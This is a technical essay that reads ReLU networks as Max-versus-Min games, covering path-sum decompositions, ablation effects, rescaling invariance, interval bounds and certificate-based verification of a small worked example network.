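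Trained networks usually stay well below these limits. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proved an upper bound on the average number of patterns at initialisation. In its experiments, the number stayed far below the maximum throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) counts regions exactly along random lines through trained networks of 160 to 384 neurons, and reports that networks make less use of their regions as the task becomes more complex. On a line, a layer of n neurons can multiply the number of regions by at most n + 1, so three layers of 64 neurons allow up to 274,625. This bound allows the small network 3 · 2 = 6 regions on the line x2 = 5, and it has four.

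Many of the regions that do occur are nearly redundant. Plate and colleagues cite earlier work in which neighbouring regions of trained networks often had similar affine functions. Their method exploits this by fixing neurons that are almost always on or almost always off, and merging neurons whose activation patterns are highly correlated. In a design problem from chemical engineering, the reduced networks cut solving time by 40 to 50 per cent and gave solutions within 1 per cent of the reference. In the game, this amounts to removing decisions that nearly always go the same way. The results suggest that many differences between policies matter little to the prediction.

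However, listing every policy of a large network is unlikely to be practical. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting regions is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer, so it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With two or more hidden layers, even deciding whether there is more than one region is NP-hard.

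### Saddle points as statements about forced gates

The optimal policies come with a guarantee that a list of active neurons does not show. A neuron's gate is open if the neuron passes on its pre-activation, and closed if it outputs 0. A player who departs from the optimal policy forces a gate open or closed on the routes where that player has the turn, while every other gate stays as it was. By the saddle-point inequalities, no such departure by Max can raise the result, and none by Min can lower it.

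At (10, 5) both players continue everywhere, and we can check all the alternatives. Against Min's optimal policy, Max's eight policies give only three different results:

- 86, if Max continues at the output neuron and at hidden neuron 1;
- −58, if Max continues at the output neuron but stops at hidden neuron 1, since 7 − 65 = −58;
- 0, if Max stops at the output neuron.

Against Max's optimal policy, each of Min's eight policies gives 86 if it continues at hidden neuron 2 and 151 if it stops there. So 86 is the highest result Max can guarantee and the lowest Min can guarantee.

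The guarantee also covers gates forced open, such as hidden neuron 2's gate at (30, 5), where Min should stop. It covers any number of simultaneous changes, as long as they all belong to one player. In a network with 100 neurons, each player has 2^100 policies, and a single run of the network establishes that none of them does better than the activation pattern against the other player's optimal policy.

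### Why this does not predict an ablation

Researchers often ablate a neuron to learn what it does, which here means setting its output to 0. Ablation differs in two ways from forcing a player to stop, though the two look similar.

Forcing a player to stop at a neuron can give a different result from ablating that neuron, partly because the neurons between it and the output respond to the ablation. At (10, 5), making Max stop at hidden neuron 1 gives −58, because the output gate stays open. Ablating the neuron gives 0, because the output neuron's pre-activation becomes −58 and its gate closes. The response makes the effect smaller here, but it can also create an effect where a forced stop has none. At (0, 0), Max stops at the output neuron, so making Min stop at hidden neuron 2 leaves the result at 0. Ablating hidden neuron 2 raises the output neuron's pre-activation from −74 to 7 + 84 =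 91, which opens its gate and changes the output to 91. The effect of a forced stop is therefore not an upper bound on the effect of an ablation.

Second, an ablation shuts the neuron's Max state and its Min state together. The saddle-point inequalities cover departures by one player at a time, and they say nothing when both depart. The small network is too shallow to show the consequence, because play reaches each hidden neuron with only one of the players to move. One more layer is enough:

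h = max(0, x)
u = max(0, h)
v = max(0, 3h − 6)
output = max(0, 10 + u − v)

At x = 4, h = 4, u = 4 and v = 6, so the output is 10 + 4 − 6 = 8. Max moves at h if play arrives through u, and Min moves there if play arrives through v. If only Max stops at h, the result falls to 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. If only Min stops at h, Min continues at v without the gain from h and pays Max the 6 from the negative bias, so the result rises to 10 + 4 + 6 = 20. So 4 ≤ 8 ≤ 20, as the inequalities require.

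Ablating h sets both u and v to 0, so the output becomes 10. This raises the output from 8 at x = 4 and lowers it from 11 at x = 1. We therefore can't predict even the direction of the effect from knowing that h is active or that both players continue there.

The direction of an ablation's effect is predictable in one case, when every route from the output to the neuron gives the turn to the same player. The ablation then takes an option away from that player alone. Removing one of Max's options can't raise the value, even after all the other gates have adjusted. Ablating hidden neuron 1 of the small network therefore never raises the output, and ablating hidden neuron 2 never lowers it. The weights 2 and −5 already make that obvious in this network, but in deeper networks with weights of both signs, many neurons will be like h.

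### What a player's aim adds to an active neuron

We can describe hidden neuron 2 at (10, 5) by saying that its pre-activation is 13, or by saying that Min moves there and continues because continuing lowers Min's payment. The second description sounds more like an explanation, and the question is whether it contains anything more.

One objection is that the choice to continue only restates the sign of the pre-activation. It is less informative than the pre-activation itself, since Max continues at 72 and would also continue at 0.01. The players' aims also do not come from anything the network has learned, since the game assigns them in advance, even for a network with random weights. Other games also fit the network. *Playing the Network Backward* calls its own games "representation theorems, not mechanistic inevitabilities", because the architecture does not determine a single game, class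 of policies or discount. If another game could give the same neuron a different player with a different aim, we learn little about the neuron from the aim.

The case in favour depends more on whose turn it is than on what that player chooses. "Hidden neuron 2 is active" doesn't show whether the neuron's activity supports or opposes the output, whereas "Min continues at hidden neuron 2" shows that it opposes the output along the routes where Min moves there. This matters most for a neuron that does both. In the three-layer example at x = 4, the gradient of the output with respect to h is 1 − 3 = −2, so the two roles partly cancel. In the game they stay separate, with Max's move at h worth 4 to Max and Min's move there worth 12 to Min. Adding up the positive and negative routes separately gives the same two numbers without a game, but neither the activation pattern nor the gradient suggests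 that calculation.

Describing players by their aims also lets us ask what they would do if their aims were different. *Playing the Network Backward* introduces risk-averse players, who are less willing to continue when a pre-activation is sensitive to noise in the input. Such a player estimates the pre-activation's mean μ and standard deviation σ under that noise, and continues only if μ + λσ is positive, where λ is a negative number that sets how cautious the player is. Suppose the inputs 10 and 5 each carry independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, and λ is −2. At hidden neuron 1, σ is about 31.9, so μ + λσ is about 72 − 63.8 = 8.2, and the player continues. At hidden neuron 2, σ is about 6.7, so μ + λσ is about 13 − 13.4 = −0.4, and the player stops even though the neuron is active.

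An engineer could move the threshold this way without mentioning players. But the game gives a reason to move it in the same direction at both kinds of state, because z is what the player to move expects to gain by continuing, whether that player is Max or Min. The cautious policy, however, is no longer optimal in the original game and no longer reproduces the network's output. The players' choices then describe a modified calculation, and we would need experiments to find out whether it explains the network better.

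## The output as a sum over paths

Once both players have fixed their policies, whether optimal or cautious, only chance affects the course of play. The game becomes a Markov chain with rewards, in which the next state depends only on the current one and each state gives a fixed reward. The expected total reward is an average over the possible paths. With the optimal policies, this average equals the network's output, so the output can be split into contributions from separate paths through the network.

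### From the recursion to the path formula

With fixed policies, the Shapley-Bellman recursion no longer contains a maximum or a minimum. A state has the value 0 if the player there stops. If the player continues, the value is

V(s) = r(s) + γ(s) Σ P(s′ | s) V(s′).

We can replace each V(s′) on the right with its own equation, do the same for the values that appear next, and go on until only terminal rewards remain. Every replacement brings in one more probability and one more discount factor. The result has one term for each trajectory α that the policies allow:

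V = Σ P(α) r(α).

Here P(α) is the product of the transition probabilities along the trajectory. The total reward r(α) is

r(α) = r(s1) + γ(s1) r(s2) + γ(s1) γ(s2) r(s3) + …,

where s1, s2, s3, … are the states in order. If a player stops, the trajectory ends there and nothing more is added. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos prove this for any pair of policies in their Proposition 3. Their Proposition 5 uses the policies that are optimal for the input x, so the sum equals the network's output.

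The printed formula has two slips. It adds the terminal reward only for trajectories with L steps, but play from stage 1 to stage L takes L − 1 steps, so the inputs would never enter the sum. The definition of an allowed trajectory also does not require the player at the starting state to continue, so at (0, 0), where Max stops at once, the sum would be −74 instead of 0. The proof describes the trajectories correctly.

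### Four trajectories and seven terms

At (10, 5) both players continue everywhere, which leaves four trajectories.

| Trajectory from the output neuron | Probability | Total reward | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| hidden neuron 1, then x1 | 14/105 | 7 + 294 + 1050 = 1351 | 180.1 |
| hidden neuron 1, then x2 | 16/105 | 7 + 294 − 525 = −224 | −34.1 |
| hidden neuron 2, then x1 | 25/105 | 7 − 231 + 210 = −14 | −3.3 |
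| hidden neuron 2, then x2 | 50/105 | 7 − 231 + 105 = −119 | −56.7 |

The products add up to 86, but they are hard to interpret because each one mixes an input with two biases. All four products include the output neuron's bias of 7. It is clearer to give every reward its own term. From here on, a path is the route from the output neuron to one reward, which may be a bias or an input. The small network has seven paths.

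| Reward | Where play collects it | Probability | Discounted weight | Signed contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bias 7 | output neuron | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| bias 42 | hidden neuron 1 | 0.29 | 2 | 84 |
| bias 33 | hidden neuron 2 | 0.71 | 5 | −165 |
| x1 = 10 | through hidden neuron 1 | 0.13 | 14 | 140 |
| x2 = 5 | through hidden neuron 1 | 0.15 | 16 | −80 |
| x1 = 10 | through hidden neuron 2 | 0.24 | 5 | 50 |
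| x2 = 5 | through hidden neuron 2 | 0.48 | 10 | 50 |

In the last three columns, the probability is the chance that play follows the path. The discounted weight is this probability times the discount factors along the path, which equals the product of the path's absolute weights. The signed contribution is the discounted weight times the reward, negated if Min collects the reward. The three can rank paths differently. Play reaches x2 through hidden neuron 2 almost half the time, and this path contributes 50. The path to x1 through hidden neuron 1 contributes 140, although play follows it only 13 per cent of the time.

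The two x1 terms add up to 19 · 10 = 190, the two x2 terms to −6 · 5 = −30, and the three bias terms to −74. These are the values of the three terms in 19x1 − 6x2 − 74, the affine function that the network computes when all its neurons are active. The coefficients 19 and −6 are also the gradient, which *Playing the Network Backward* obtains from the occupation measures of a closely related game. Unlike the coefficients, the separate path terms show that both of x1's paths raise the output, while one of x2's paths raises it and the other lowers it.

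A term's signed contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because the path formula holds for the policies at the actual input, and a change to the network can change those policies. For example, the bias of hidden neuron 2 contributes −165, but setting it to 0 would raise the output by only 65, to 151. The neuron's pre-activation would then be −20, so Min would stop there, and the two input terms of 50 each would disappear as well.

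### The comparison with the Feynman-Kac formula

Gaubert and Vlassopoulos call their result a formula of Feynman-Kac type. The original Feynman-Kac formula comes from the mathematics of diffusion, which describes processes such as the spread of heat. To find the temperature at a point on a metal bar an hour from now, one can solve a differential equation that updates the temperature of the whole bar in tiny steps. One can get the same answer by sending random walkers out from that point for an hour and averaging the current temperatures at the places where they end up. If the bar gains or loses heat during the hour, each walker's contribution to the average is adjusted for the gains and losses along its path.

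In the game, the recursion corresponds to the differential equation, and the trajectories correspond to the walkers' paths. The network's inputs correspond to today's temperatures, the biases to heat gained or lost along the way, and the discount factors to the multipliers in a walker's account. All the sums are finite, so the technical difficulties of the continuous case do not arise.

A more important difference is that the heat equation is linear, and its walkers follow the same rules whatever the starting temperatures are. The game becomes linear only after the policies are fixed, and the right policies depend on the input. Finding where the walkers should stop requires running the network, which already gives the output.

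The Feynman-Kac formula is often useful because simulating walkers can be easier than solving the equation. Here, simulation is harder. At (10, 5), the total reward of a single play has a standard deviation of about 500 around its mean of 86, so estimating the output with a standard error of 1 would take about 250,000 plays. The recursion finds the output exactly by evaluating three neurons. The path formula is therefore of interest for the parts it divides the output into.

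### Why the probabilities do not measure importance

How often play visits a neuron is not a reliable measure of the neuron's importance. As the doubling of hidden neuron 1 showed, rescaling a neuron changes the transition probabilities without changing the network's function. If we multiply that neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, to 0.2, the chance of moving to it falls from 2/7 to 0.2/5.2, or about 0.04. With a factor of λ instead of 10, the chance is 2/(2 + 5λ), so a suitable λ can produce any probability between 0 and 1.

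Rescaling the hidden neurons doesn't change the product of the weights along a path, and *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2022) gives a short proof for networks of any depth. If we scale each hidden neuron i by a positive factor λi, the weight from neuron j to neuron i is multiplied by λi/λj. Along a path, each hidden neuron's factor appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so the factors cancel. They also cancel along a path that starts at a bias, because the bias is multiplied by its own neuron's factor.

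Rescaling therefore leaves the seven signed contributions unchanged, but it can change the four products P(α) r(α) in Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's formula. The first changes from 180.1 to 179.3 in the rescaled network, because the formula divides the output neuron's bias among the trajectories according to their probabilities. The total remains 86.

Stock and Gribonval (2021) also prove a converse in *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability*. If every hidden neuron lies on at least one path of nonzero weights from an input to an output, then the path products and the signs of the individual weights together determine all the weights and biases up to rescaling. Someone who knows the path products and where the turn changes can therefore learn only the arbitrary scale from the transition probabilities.

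A convention can fix the scale. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*, use a normalised form in which the incoming weights of every neuron except the output neurons have size 1. If we measure size by the sum of absolute values, every hidden neuron then has a discount factor of 1. In the small network, the output neuron's discount factor becomes 45, and play moves to hidden neuron 1 with probability 2/3, which now makes it the more likely of the two. The four routes to the inputs have probabilities 14/45, 16/45, 5/45 and 10/45, which are their discounted weights divided by the sum of those weights. The convention makes the probabilities well defined, but they then only repeat information already in the path products.

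This can matter in practice for pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. The usual method removes the weights with the smallest absolute values. Gonon and colleagues instead score each weight by the sum of the absolute path products that include it. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the two methods gave the same test accuracy after retraining when they removed 10 to 80 per cent of the weights. After a random rescaling, the usual method chose different weights and its accuracy dropped sharply, while the path-based method chose the same weights as before.

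In the small network, for example, the smallest weight is the −1 from x1 to hidden neuron 2, and removing it lowers the output at (10, 5) from 86 to 36. In the rescaled version, the smallest weight is 0.2, and removing it disconnects hidden neuron 1, which lowers the output to 0. In both versions, the path-based score is 5 for the weight of −1 and 114 for the outgoing weight of hidden neuron 1.

The scale does affect how a network learns. *Path-conditioned training* (Lebeurrier, Vayer and Gribonval, 2026) chooses a favourable rescaling before training starts. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the network without this rescaling needed 1.5 times as many epochs (passes through the training data) to reach the same accuracy. We may therefore learn something about training from transition probabilities, but they are a poor guide to what the finished network computes.

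### Adding up more paths than anyone can list

*Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel* (Lakshminarayanan and Singh, 2020) counts d · w^h paths from the inputs to one output in a fully connected network with d inputs and h hidden layers of w neurons each. The number grows exponentially with depth. A network with 784 inputs and 12 hidden layers of 128 neurons has about 10^28 paths, and Lebeurrier and colleagues put the number for ResNet-18 at about 10^53.

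The sums over these paths still take little computation. The method starts with a weight of 1 at the output neuron and works back towards the inputs. In the small network, hidden neuron 1 receives 2 and hidden neuron 2 receives −5. Input x1 then receives 2 · 7 + (−5) · (−1) = 19, and x2 receives 2 · (−8) + (−5) · (−2) = −6. Multiplying each bias by the weight at its neuron and adding the products gives 7 + 84 − 165 = −74. In a larger network, all paths that meet at a neuron continue over the same connections, so the method adds their weights there and carries only the sum back. It skips inactive neurons and uses each remaining connection once.

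The sum can hide cancellation. Some of it becomes visible if we track two numbers per neuron, one for plays in which Max has the turn and one for plays in which Min has it. Input x1 then receives 19 and 0, while x2 receives 10 and 16. The two numbers correspond exactly to the game's two states per neuron, and tracking both takes about twice the computation.

A similar pass gives the path-norm, the sum of the absolute path products. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) shows how to compute it in a single forward pass, even for networks with skip connections and max-pooling. It also proves that the path-norm limits how fast the output can change and is never larger than the corresponding product of layer norms. For the small network, the paths from the inputs give 14 + 16 + 5 + 10 = 45, so if no input changes by more than δ, the output changes by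 at most 45δ. This bound is tighter than the 105δ given by the product of the game's largest discount factors, but looser than the 30δ reached by the steepest piece of the network. In the normalised form of the network, the discount factors also give 45δ.

None of these passes identifies the individual paths that matter most. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) presents a search for the k strongest paths. The search keeps an upper bound on path strength for each group of paths that begin the same way, and always explores the group with the highest bound next. In the paper's tests, which included the network with 10^28 paths, the running time grew roughly in proportion to k.

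They also show why individual paths can be worth finding. In a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, one neuron in the first hidden layer was active on images of a 3 but contributed almost nothing to the score for "3". Many of its 16,384 paths to that score were strong, but the positive and negative ones almost cancelled. Neither the neuron's activation nor its net contribution would reveal this cancellation.

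### Path sums without a game

Researchers had written ReLU networks as sums over paths well before Gaubert and Vlassopoulos, and the sum can be derived without the game. *GLAI* (Mestre, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof in a few lines. It writes each layer's ReLU as a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. For a given input, the network is then a product of matrices, and multiplying it out gives one term for each path. A path contributes to the output only if all its neurons are active.

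Lakshminarayanan and Singh write the same sum as the dot product of two long lists. For each path, one list contains the input value if all the gates on the path are open and 0 otherwise, and the other contains the product of the weights along the path. Their version has no biases. Stock and Gribonval include biases by adding paths that start at them. For the small network, their list of path products consists of the seven numbers needed here: 7, 84, −165, 14, −16, 5 and 10.

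Lakshminarayanan and Singh used this separation of gates from weights to test how much the gates matter. They took the gates from a trained network, kept them fixed for each input, and trained new weights from a random start. The resulting networks generalised about as well as ordinary ones, while networks with gates from early in training did worse. They conclude that the gates store almost all of what the network has learned. Since the gates are the players' optimal choices, this is evidence that the players' policies carry much of the learned information, although the experiment did not use the game.

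Mestre and colleagues use the separation to speed up training. They report that activation patterns settle early in training, so they freeze the patterns at that point and train only the weights of the paths. Training was 1.92 times faster on average across six experimental settings.

There are other exact ways to divide an output among paths. Liu and colleagues compare the output with the output at a baseline input. For each path, they average the product of the slopes along it over the straight line from the baseline to the actual input. If the baseline is (0, 0), the output neuron of the small network is inactive for the first 46.25 per cent of the line to (10, 5), so each path's score is 53.75 per cent of its input term. The scores are 75.25, −43, 26.875 and 26.875, which add up to 86, the difference between the two outputs, with no separate terms for the biases. The path from x1 through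 hidden neuron 1 scores 75.25 as a share of this difference, compared with 140 in the path sum, which explains the output itself.

For a single input, the game yields the same terms as the accounts without players. It also gives each path a probability, but this depends on the scale of the weights, as does any distance between networks that compares such probabilities. More usefully, the game relates the path sum for the right gates to the path sums for wrong ones. Proposition 3 assigns a path sum to every pair of policies, and the saddle-point inequalities order some of these sums. The other accounts take the gates from the forward pass and don't use the sums that other gates would give.

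The policies from (10, 5), where both players always continue, give the path sum 19x1 − 6x2 − 74, which can also be evaluated at other inputs. At (30, 5) only Min's choice is suboptimal, so the sum cannot be too low. It is 466, while the network outputs 431. At (0, 0) only Max's choice is suboptimal, so the sum cannot be too high. It is −74, while the network outputs 0. At (0, 20) both players' choices are suboptimal, and the inequalities do not determine whether the sum is too high or too low.

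## Bounds and certificates from the game

The saddle-point inequalities can show whether a path sum is too high or too low at a single input. Someone relying on a network usually needs a statement about a set of inputs, for example that the output stays at 50 or more whenever the first input is within 1 of 10 and the second is within 1 of 5. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos derive two tools for this from the game. One turns an interval for each input into an interval for the output, and the other uses a player's policy as a proof that an input has a given property.

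### Separating the two copies of an input

Raising x2 in the small network raises the output along one route and lowers it along another, so inserting the largest inputs doesn't give the largest output. A small change to the game gets around this. Suppose that the terminal rewards at an input's Max and Min states no longer have to be opposites. Write p1 and p2 for the rewards at the Max states, and q1 and q2 for the rewards at the Min states. The value of the small network's game is then

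V(p, q) = max(0, 7 + 2 · max(0, 42 + 7p1 + 8q2) + 5 · min(0, p1 + 2p2 − 33)).

The reward q1 is missing because play never reaches the Min state of x1. Setting p = x and q = −x gives the network's output again.

No reward has a negative multiplier in this formula or in any other ReLU net game, because the multipliers are products of probabilities and discount factors. Taking a maximum or a minimum doesn't reverse an order either, so the value is an order-preserving function of the terminal rewards, meaning that raising one can never lower the value.

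Now suppose that each input xj lies between a lower limit lj and an upper limit uj. Then xj is at most uj and −xj is at most −lj, so the output is at most V(u, −l). By the same reasoning it is at least V(l, −u). This is Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's Proposition 6. For inputs within 1 of (10, 5), it gives:

upper bound: V((11, 6), (−9, −4)) = 7 + 2 · (42 + 77 − 32) + 5 · (11 + 12 − 33) = 131
lower bound: V((9, 4), (−11, −6)) = 7 + 2 · (42 + 63 − 48) + 5 · (9 + 8 − 33) = 41

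One run of the recursion gives both bounds. With the rewards for the upper bound, the output neuron's Max state has the value 131, which is the upper bound, and its Min state has the value −41, so the lower bound is 41. The Min states here give information that the Max states don't, whereas in the original game they only mirror the Max states.

### Where the slack comes from

The true range over this box is 61 to 111, so the interval from the game extends 20 too far at each end. The upper bound uses x2 = 6 on the route through hidden neuron 2, where Max collects it, and x2 = 4 on the route through hidden neuron 1, where Min collects it, but no input has both values. Setting x2 to 4 on both routes gives 111, the true maximum.

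The path weights explain the size of the error. All three neurons are active throughout the box. The routes to x2 have a total weight of 10 where Max collects it and 16 where Min collects it. If x2 changes by 1, the output changes by 16 − 10 = 6, but the bound allows for 16 + 10 = 26, which leaves the slack of 20. x1 adds no slack, because Max collects it on both of its routes. In general, if play reaches each input with only one of the players to move, the rewards that produce the bound belong to an actual input, so the bound is exact even if some neurons switch on or off inside the box.

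The intervals for the hidden neurons' outputs, 57 to 87 and 10 to 16, are exact, so the error arises only when they are combined. The lower bound of 41 combines y1 = 57 with y2 = 16, but no input gives both values, because y1 = 57 occurs only at (9, 6) and y2 = 16 only at (9, 4).

### The same bounds in other fields

This calculation is interval bound propagation, a standard method that computes lower and upper limits for every neuron, working from the input to the output. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos note that their recursion coincides with abstract interpretation using boxes. Abstract interpretation analyses a computer program by tracking a simple set that is certain to contain all the values its variables can take, and a box is a set with one interval per variable. They add that boxes usually give coarse results, and they leave sets that record relations between variables to future work.

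Control theorists had also found the doubled, order-preserving form. They call a system mixed-monotone if a "decomposition function" separates its increasing and decreasing components (*Improving the Fidelity of Mixed-Monotone Reachable Set Approximations via State Transformations*, 2020). They use a system with n variables to build an order-preserving one with 2n variables. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that a single simulation of the larger system gives a box containing every state the original can reach. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) applies the idea to systems with neural network controllers.

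In *Comparative Analysis of Interval Reachability for Robust Implicit and Feedforward Neural Networks*, Davydov, Jafarpour and colleagues (2022) proved that for a feedforward network this construction gives the same limits as interval bound propagation, and that these limits are the best possible for each layer taken alone, as they are for the hidden layer here. The game therefore doesn't produce tighter intervals than researchers already had, but it offers an explanation of the slack, which arises at inputs that both players can collect.

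The limits of interval bounds also apply to the game. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any ReLU network that classifies three points, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their stronger result for networks with one hidden layer concerns nine or more points on a line, spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. Interval analysis cannot prove for any of these networks that the label stays the same within 0.5 of each point. Some of them do classify all these inputs correctly, so the obstacle is the method of proof, at least when it covers each interval in a single pass.

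### Bounds on the rate of change

The product of the layers' largest discount factors also bounds how much the output can change. If no input to the small network changes by more than δ, its output changes by at most 105δ. The smallest constant for which this holds is 30, the network's Lipschitz constant in the sup norm.

Suppose a classifier accepts an input if the output is 50 or more. The output at (10, 5) is 86, so it can fall by 36 before the decision changes. The table compares what each method can prove.

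| Method | Output if no input changes by more than 1 | Largest change for which the method proves acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| product of discount factors (105) | 0 to 191 | 0.34 |
| interval bound from the game | 41 to 131 | 0.80 |
| true Lipschitz constant (30) | 56 to 116 | 1.20 |
| exact range | 61 to 111 | 1.44 |

The interval bound is tighter than the product of discount factors here because it applies each hidden neuron's own discount factor, which gives 2 · 15 + 5 · 3 = 45. The product applies the larger discount factor to both neurons, which gives (2 + 5) · 15 = 105. Rescaling the hidden neurons changes the product but not the interval bound. The interval cannot extend further from the actual output than the path-norm of 45 allows, since no terminal reward can affect the value by more than the total weight of the routes that lead to it. It extends exactly that far in this box because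 every neuron is active.

Even the true Lipschitz constant gives a wider range than the exact range. The constant is 30 because of a linear region outside the box, and within the box it is only 25. Davydov and colleagues show that the exact range is never wider than the range implied by even a local Lipschitz constant, but they point out that computing the exact range is generally intractable.

Computing the true Lipschitz constant is hard too. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer, including in the sup norm. The paper also shows that the sup-norm constant is easier to compute when no weight after the first layer is negative, which in the game means that Min never has a decision to make. The computation can still take a long time for these networks,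 but the time grows steeply only with the number of inputs. For a fixed number of inputs, it grows moderately with the size of the network.

### A policy as a certificate

Interval bounds let both players adapt to whatever rewards they face, whereas Gaubert and Vlassopoulos's other tool fixes one player's policy in advance. They consider a single-output network that accepts an input if the output is at least α, rejects it if the output is at most β, and otherwise leaves it unclassified.

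If Max follows a fixed policy π and Min responds as well as possible, the resulting value f^π(x) is a lower bound on the network's output, because Max might do better with another policy. For each of Min's policies, the expected total is an affine function of the input, and Min picks the policy with the smallest total. So f^π is the minimum of finitely many affine functions, which makes it concave. The condition f^π(x) ≥ α is therefore a finite set of linear inequalities. The inputs that satisfy them form a polyhedron, a convex region with flat sides, and the network is guaranteed to accept every input in it.

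Their Proposition 7 states that the set of accepted inputs is the union of these polyhedra, one for each of Max's policies. An accepted input x lies in the polyhedron of any policy π that is optimal for x, because f^π(x) then equals the network's output. The same holds for rejection with the roles reversed. Fixing a policy for Min gives a convex upper bound on the output and a polyhedron of inputs that the network certainly rejects. Gaubert and Vlassopoulos compare Max to a prosecutor trying to certify that the input has a property, and Min to the defence trying to certify the opposite.

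In the small network, let α = 50 and let Max's policy be to continue everywhere. Min's only relevant decision is at hidden neuron 2. If Min stops there, the expected total is 14x1 − 16x2 + 91, and if Min continues, it is 19x1 − 6x2 − 74. Both must be at least 50, so the polyhedron consists of the inputs with

14x1 − 16x2 ≥ −41 and 19x1 − 6x2 ≥ 124.

This single polyhedron is the whole accepted set. If Max stops at the output neuron, the total is 0. If Max continues there but stops at hidden neuron 1, the total is 7 plus something that is never positive. Neither can reach 50, so the polyhedra of all Max's other policies either are empty or coincide with this one. (Max can also choose differently at states that play never reaches, which makes no difference.)

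The polyhedron contains both (10, 5), where hidden neuron 2 is active, and (30, 5), where it is inactive, so one certificate covers parts of two activation patterns. A proof based on the linear region around (10, 5) would need the extra condition x1 + 2x2 < 33 to keep hidden neuron 2 active, which excludes (30, 5). The certificate doesn't need that condition because it allows for both of Min's choices. The game's advantage over a list of active neurons is that it shows which neurons can switch without invalidating the proof, and in this case they are the ones where Min moves.

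One policy is not always enough. Let β = 20, and consider what Min can certify. If Min continues at hidden neuron 2, the certainly rejected inputs are those with

x1 + 2x2 ≤ 35.6 and 19x1 − 6x2 ≤ 94.

If Min stops there, they are the inputs with 14x1 − 16x2 ≤ −71. The input (0, 0) belongs only to the first polyhedron and (0, 20) only to the second, so we need both policies to describe the rejected set.

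### Cheap questions and expensive ones

We check a certificate for one input by running the recursion with Max's choices fixed and Min's free. This takes about as much work as running the network, which gives the output directly, so a certificate is useful only for questions about many inputs.

With Max's policy fixed, finding an input that the policy certifies means maximising a concave piecewise-linear function. This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. For example, the small network outputs 0 at (0, 0), and the polyhedron shows that the smallest change to the two inputs that makes the network accept is 4.96, at (4.96, −4.96). For a larger network, one would solve a linear program for each of Max's policies and take the smallest answer. The difficulty is that a network with N neurons can have 2^N policies for Max.

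Checking that a policy certifies every input in a box is harder, because it means minimising a concave function. Such a function reaches its minimum over a box at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. The four corners of the box around (10, 5) give 73, 61, 111 and 99. All are above 50, so the policy "always continue" certifies the whole box. The interval bound of 41 was too low to do this. Checking the corners is valid only because Max's policy is fixed. The network's output can be lower between two corners than at either of them. For example, it is 2 at (4, 0) and 7 at (4, 20), but 0 at (4, 10).

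A box with d inputs has 2^d corners, which is far too many for an image. A general shortcut is unlikely, as we can see from Max Cut, a well-known NP-hard problem. The task there is to divide the points of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each point i an input xi between 0 and 1, and give each edge between points i and j two hidden neurons, max(0, xi − xj) and max(0, xj − xi). Their outputs add up to |xi − xj|. If the graph has m edges, let the network compute

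output = max(0, m + 1 − the sum of all hidden outputs).

Max's only relevant decision is whether to continue at the output neuron. With that decision fixed at "continue", the lowest value over the box is m + 1 minus the largest possible cut. For a triangle, at most two of the three edges can run between the groups, so the lowest value is 4 − 2 = 2. A fast way to check one policy over any box would therefore solve Max Cut.

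Even if every such check were fast, there might be no single policy that covers the box, and we might have to combine a great many. A negative answer is much easier to prove, since one input in the box that the network doesn't accept is enough.

### Why verification is hard in general

These difficulties arise in any formulation of the verification problem. Froese and colleagues study one of its simplest forms, deciding whether a network without a ReLU at the output has a positive output for some input. This is NP-hard even with one hidden layer. Approximating a network's maximum within any constant factor is also NP-hard.

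The problem can be hard even when there are few inputs. The straightforward method is to list all the linear regions and solve a linear program in each. For d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons, this takes roughly n^(hd) steps, multiplied by a factor that grows more slowly. With 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 neurons, n^(hd) is already 10^20. Froese and colleagues prove that no method is substantially faster in the worst case, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve logical satisfiability problems. This limit also applies to searching through policies instead of regions, though that might still be faster on the networks people use in practice.

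The one-player case is again easier, though only for lower bounds. If Min never has a decision, the output is a convex piecewise-linear function of the input, and minimising it over a box is a linear program. We can then quickly prove that the output never falls below α. Proving that it never rises above β remains hard, because that means maximising a convex function.

### How verifiers work in practice

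The leading verifiers use branch and bound, which combines quick bounds with division into cases. For example, for inputs within 1 of (10, 5), the interval bound gives a lower limit of 41, which is too low to prove acceptance. If we divide this box at x2 = 5, the lower limit becomes 57 for the half with smaller x2 and 51 for the other. Both exceed 50, so the proof is complete. If either half had failed, we would have divided it again. A verifier can also branch on whether a neuron is active or inactive. In the game, this amounts to fixing what both players do at that neuron and restricting the inputs to those for which that choice is right.

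Better bounds reduce the number of cases. Linear bound propagation carries formulas instead of numbers from layer to layer. In the small network, it adds the two coefficients of x2, −16 and 10, before substituting any limits, so it finds the exact minimum of 61 without branching.

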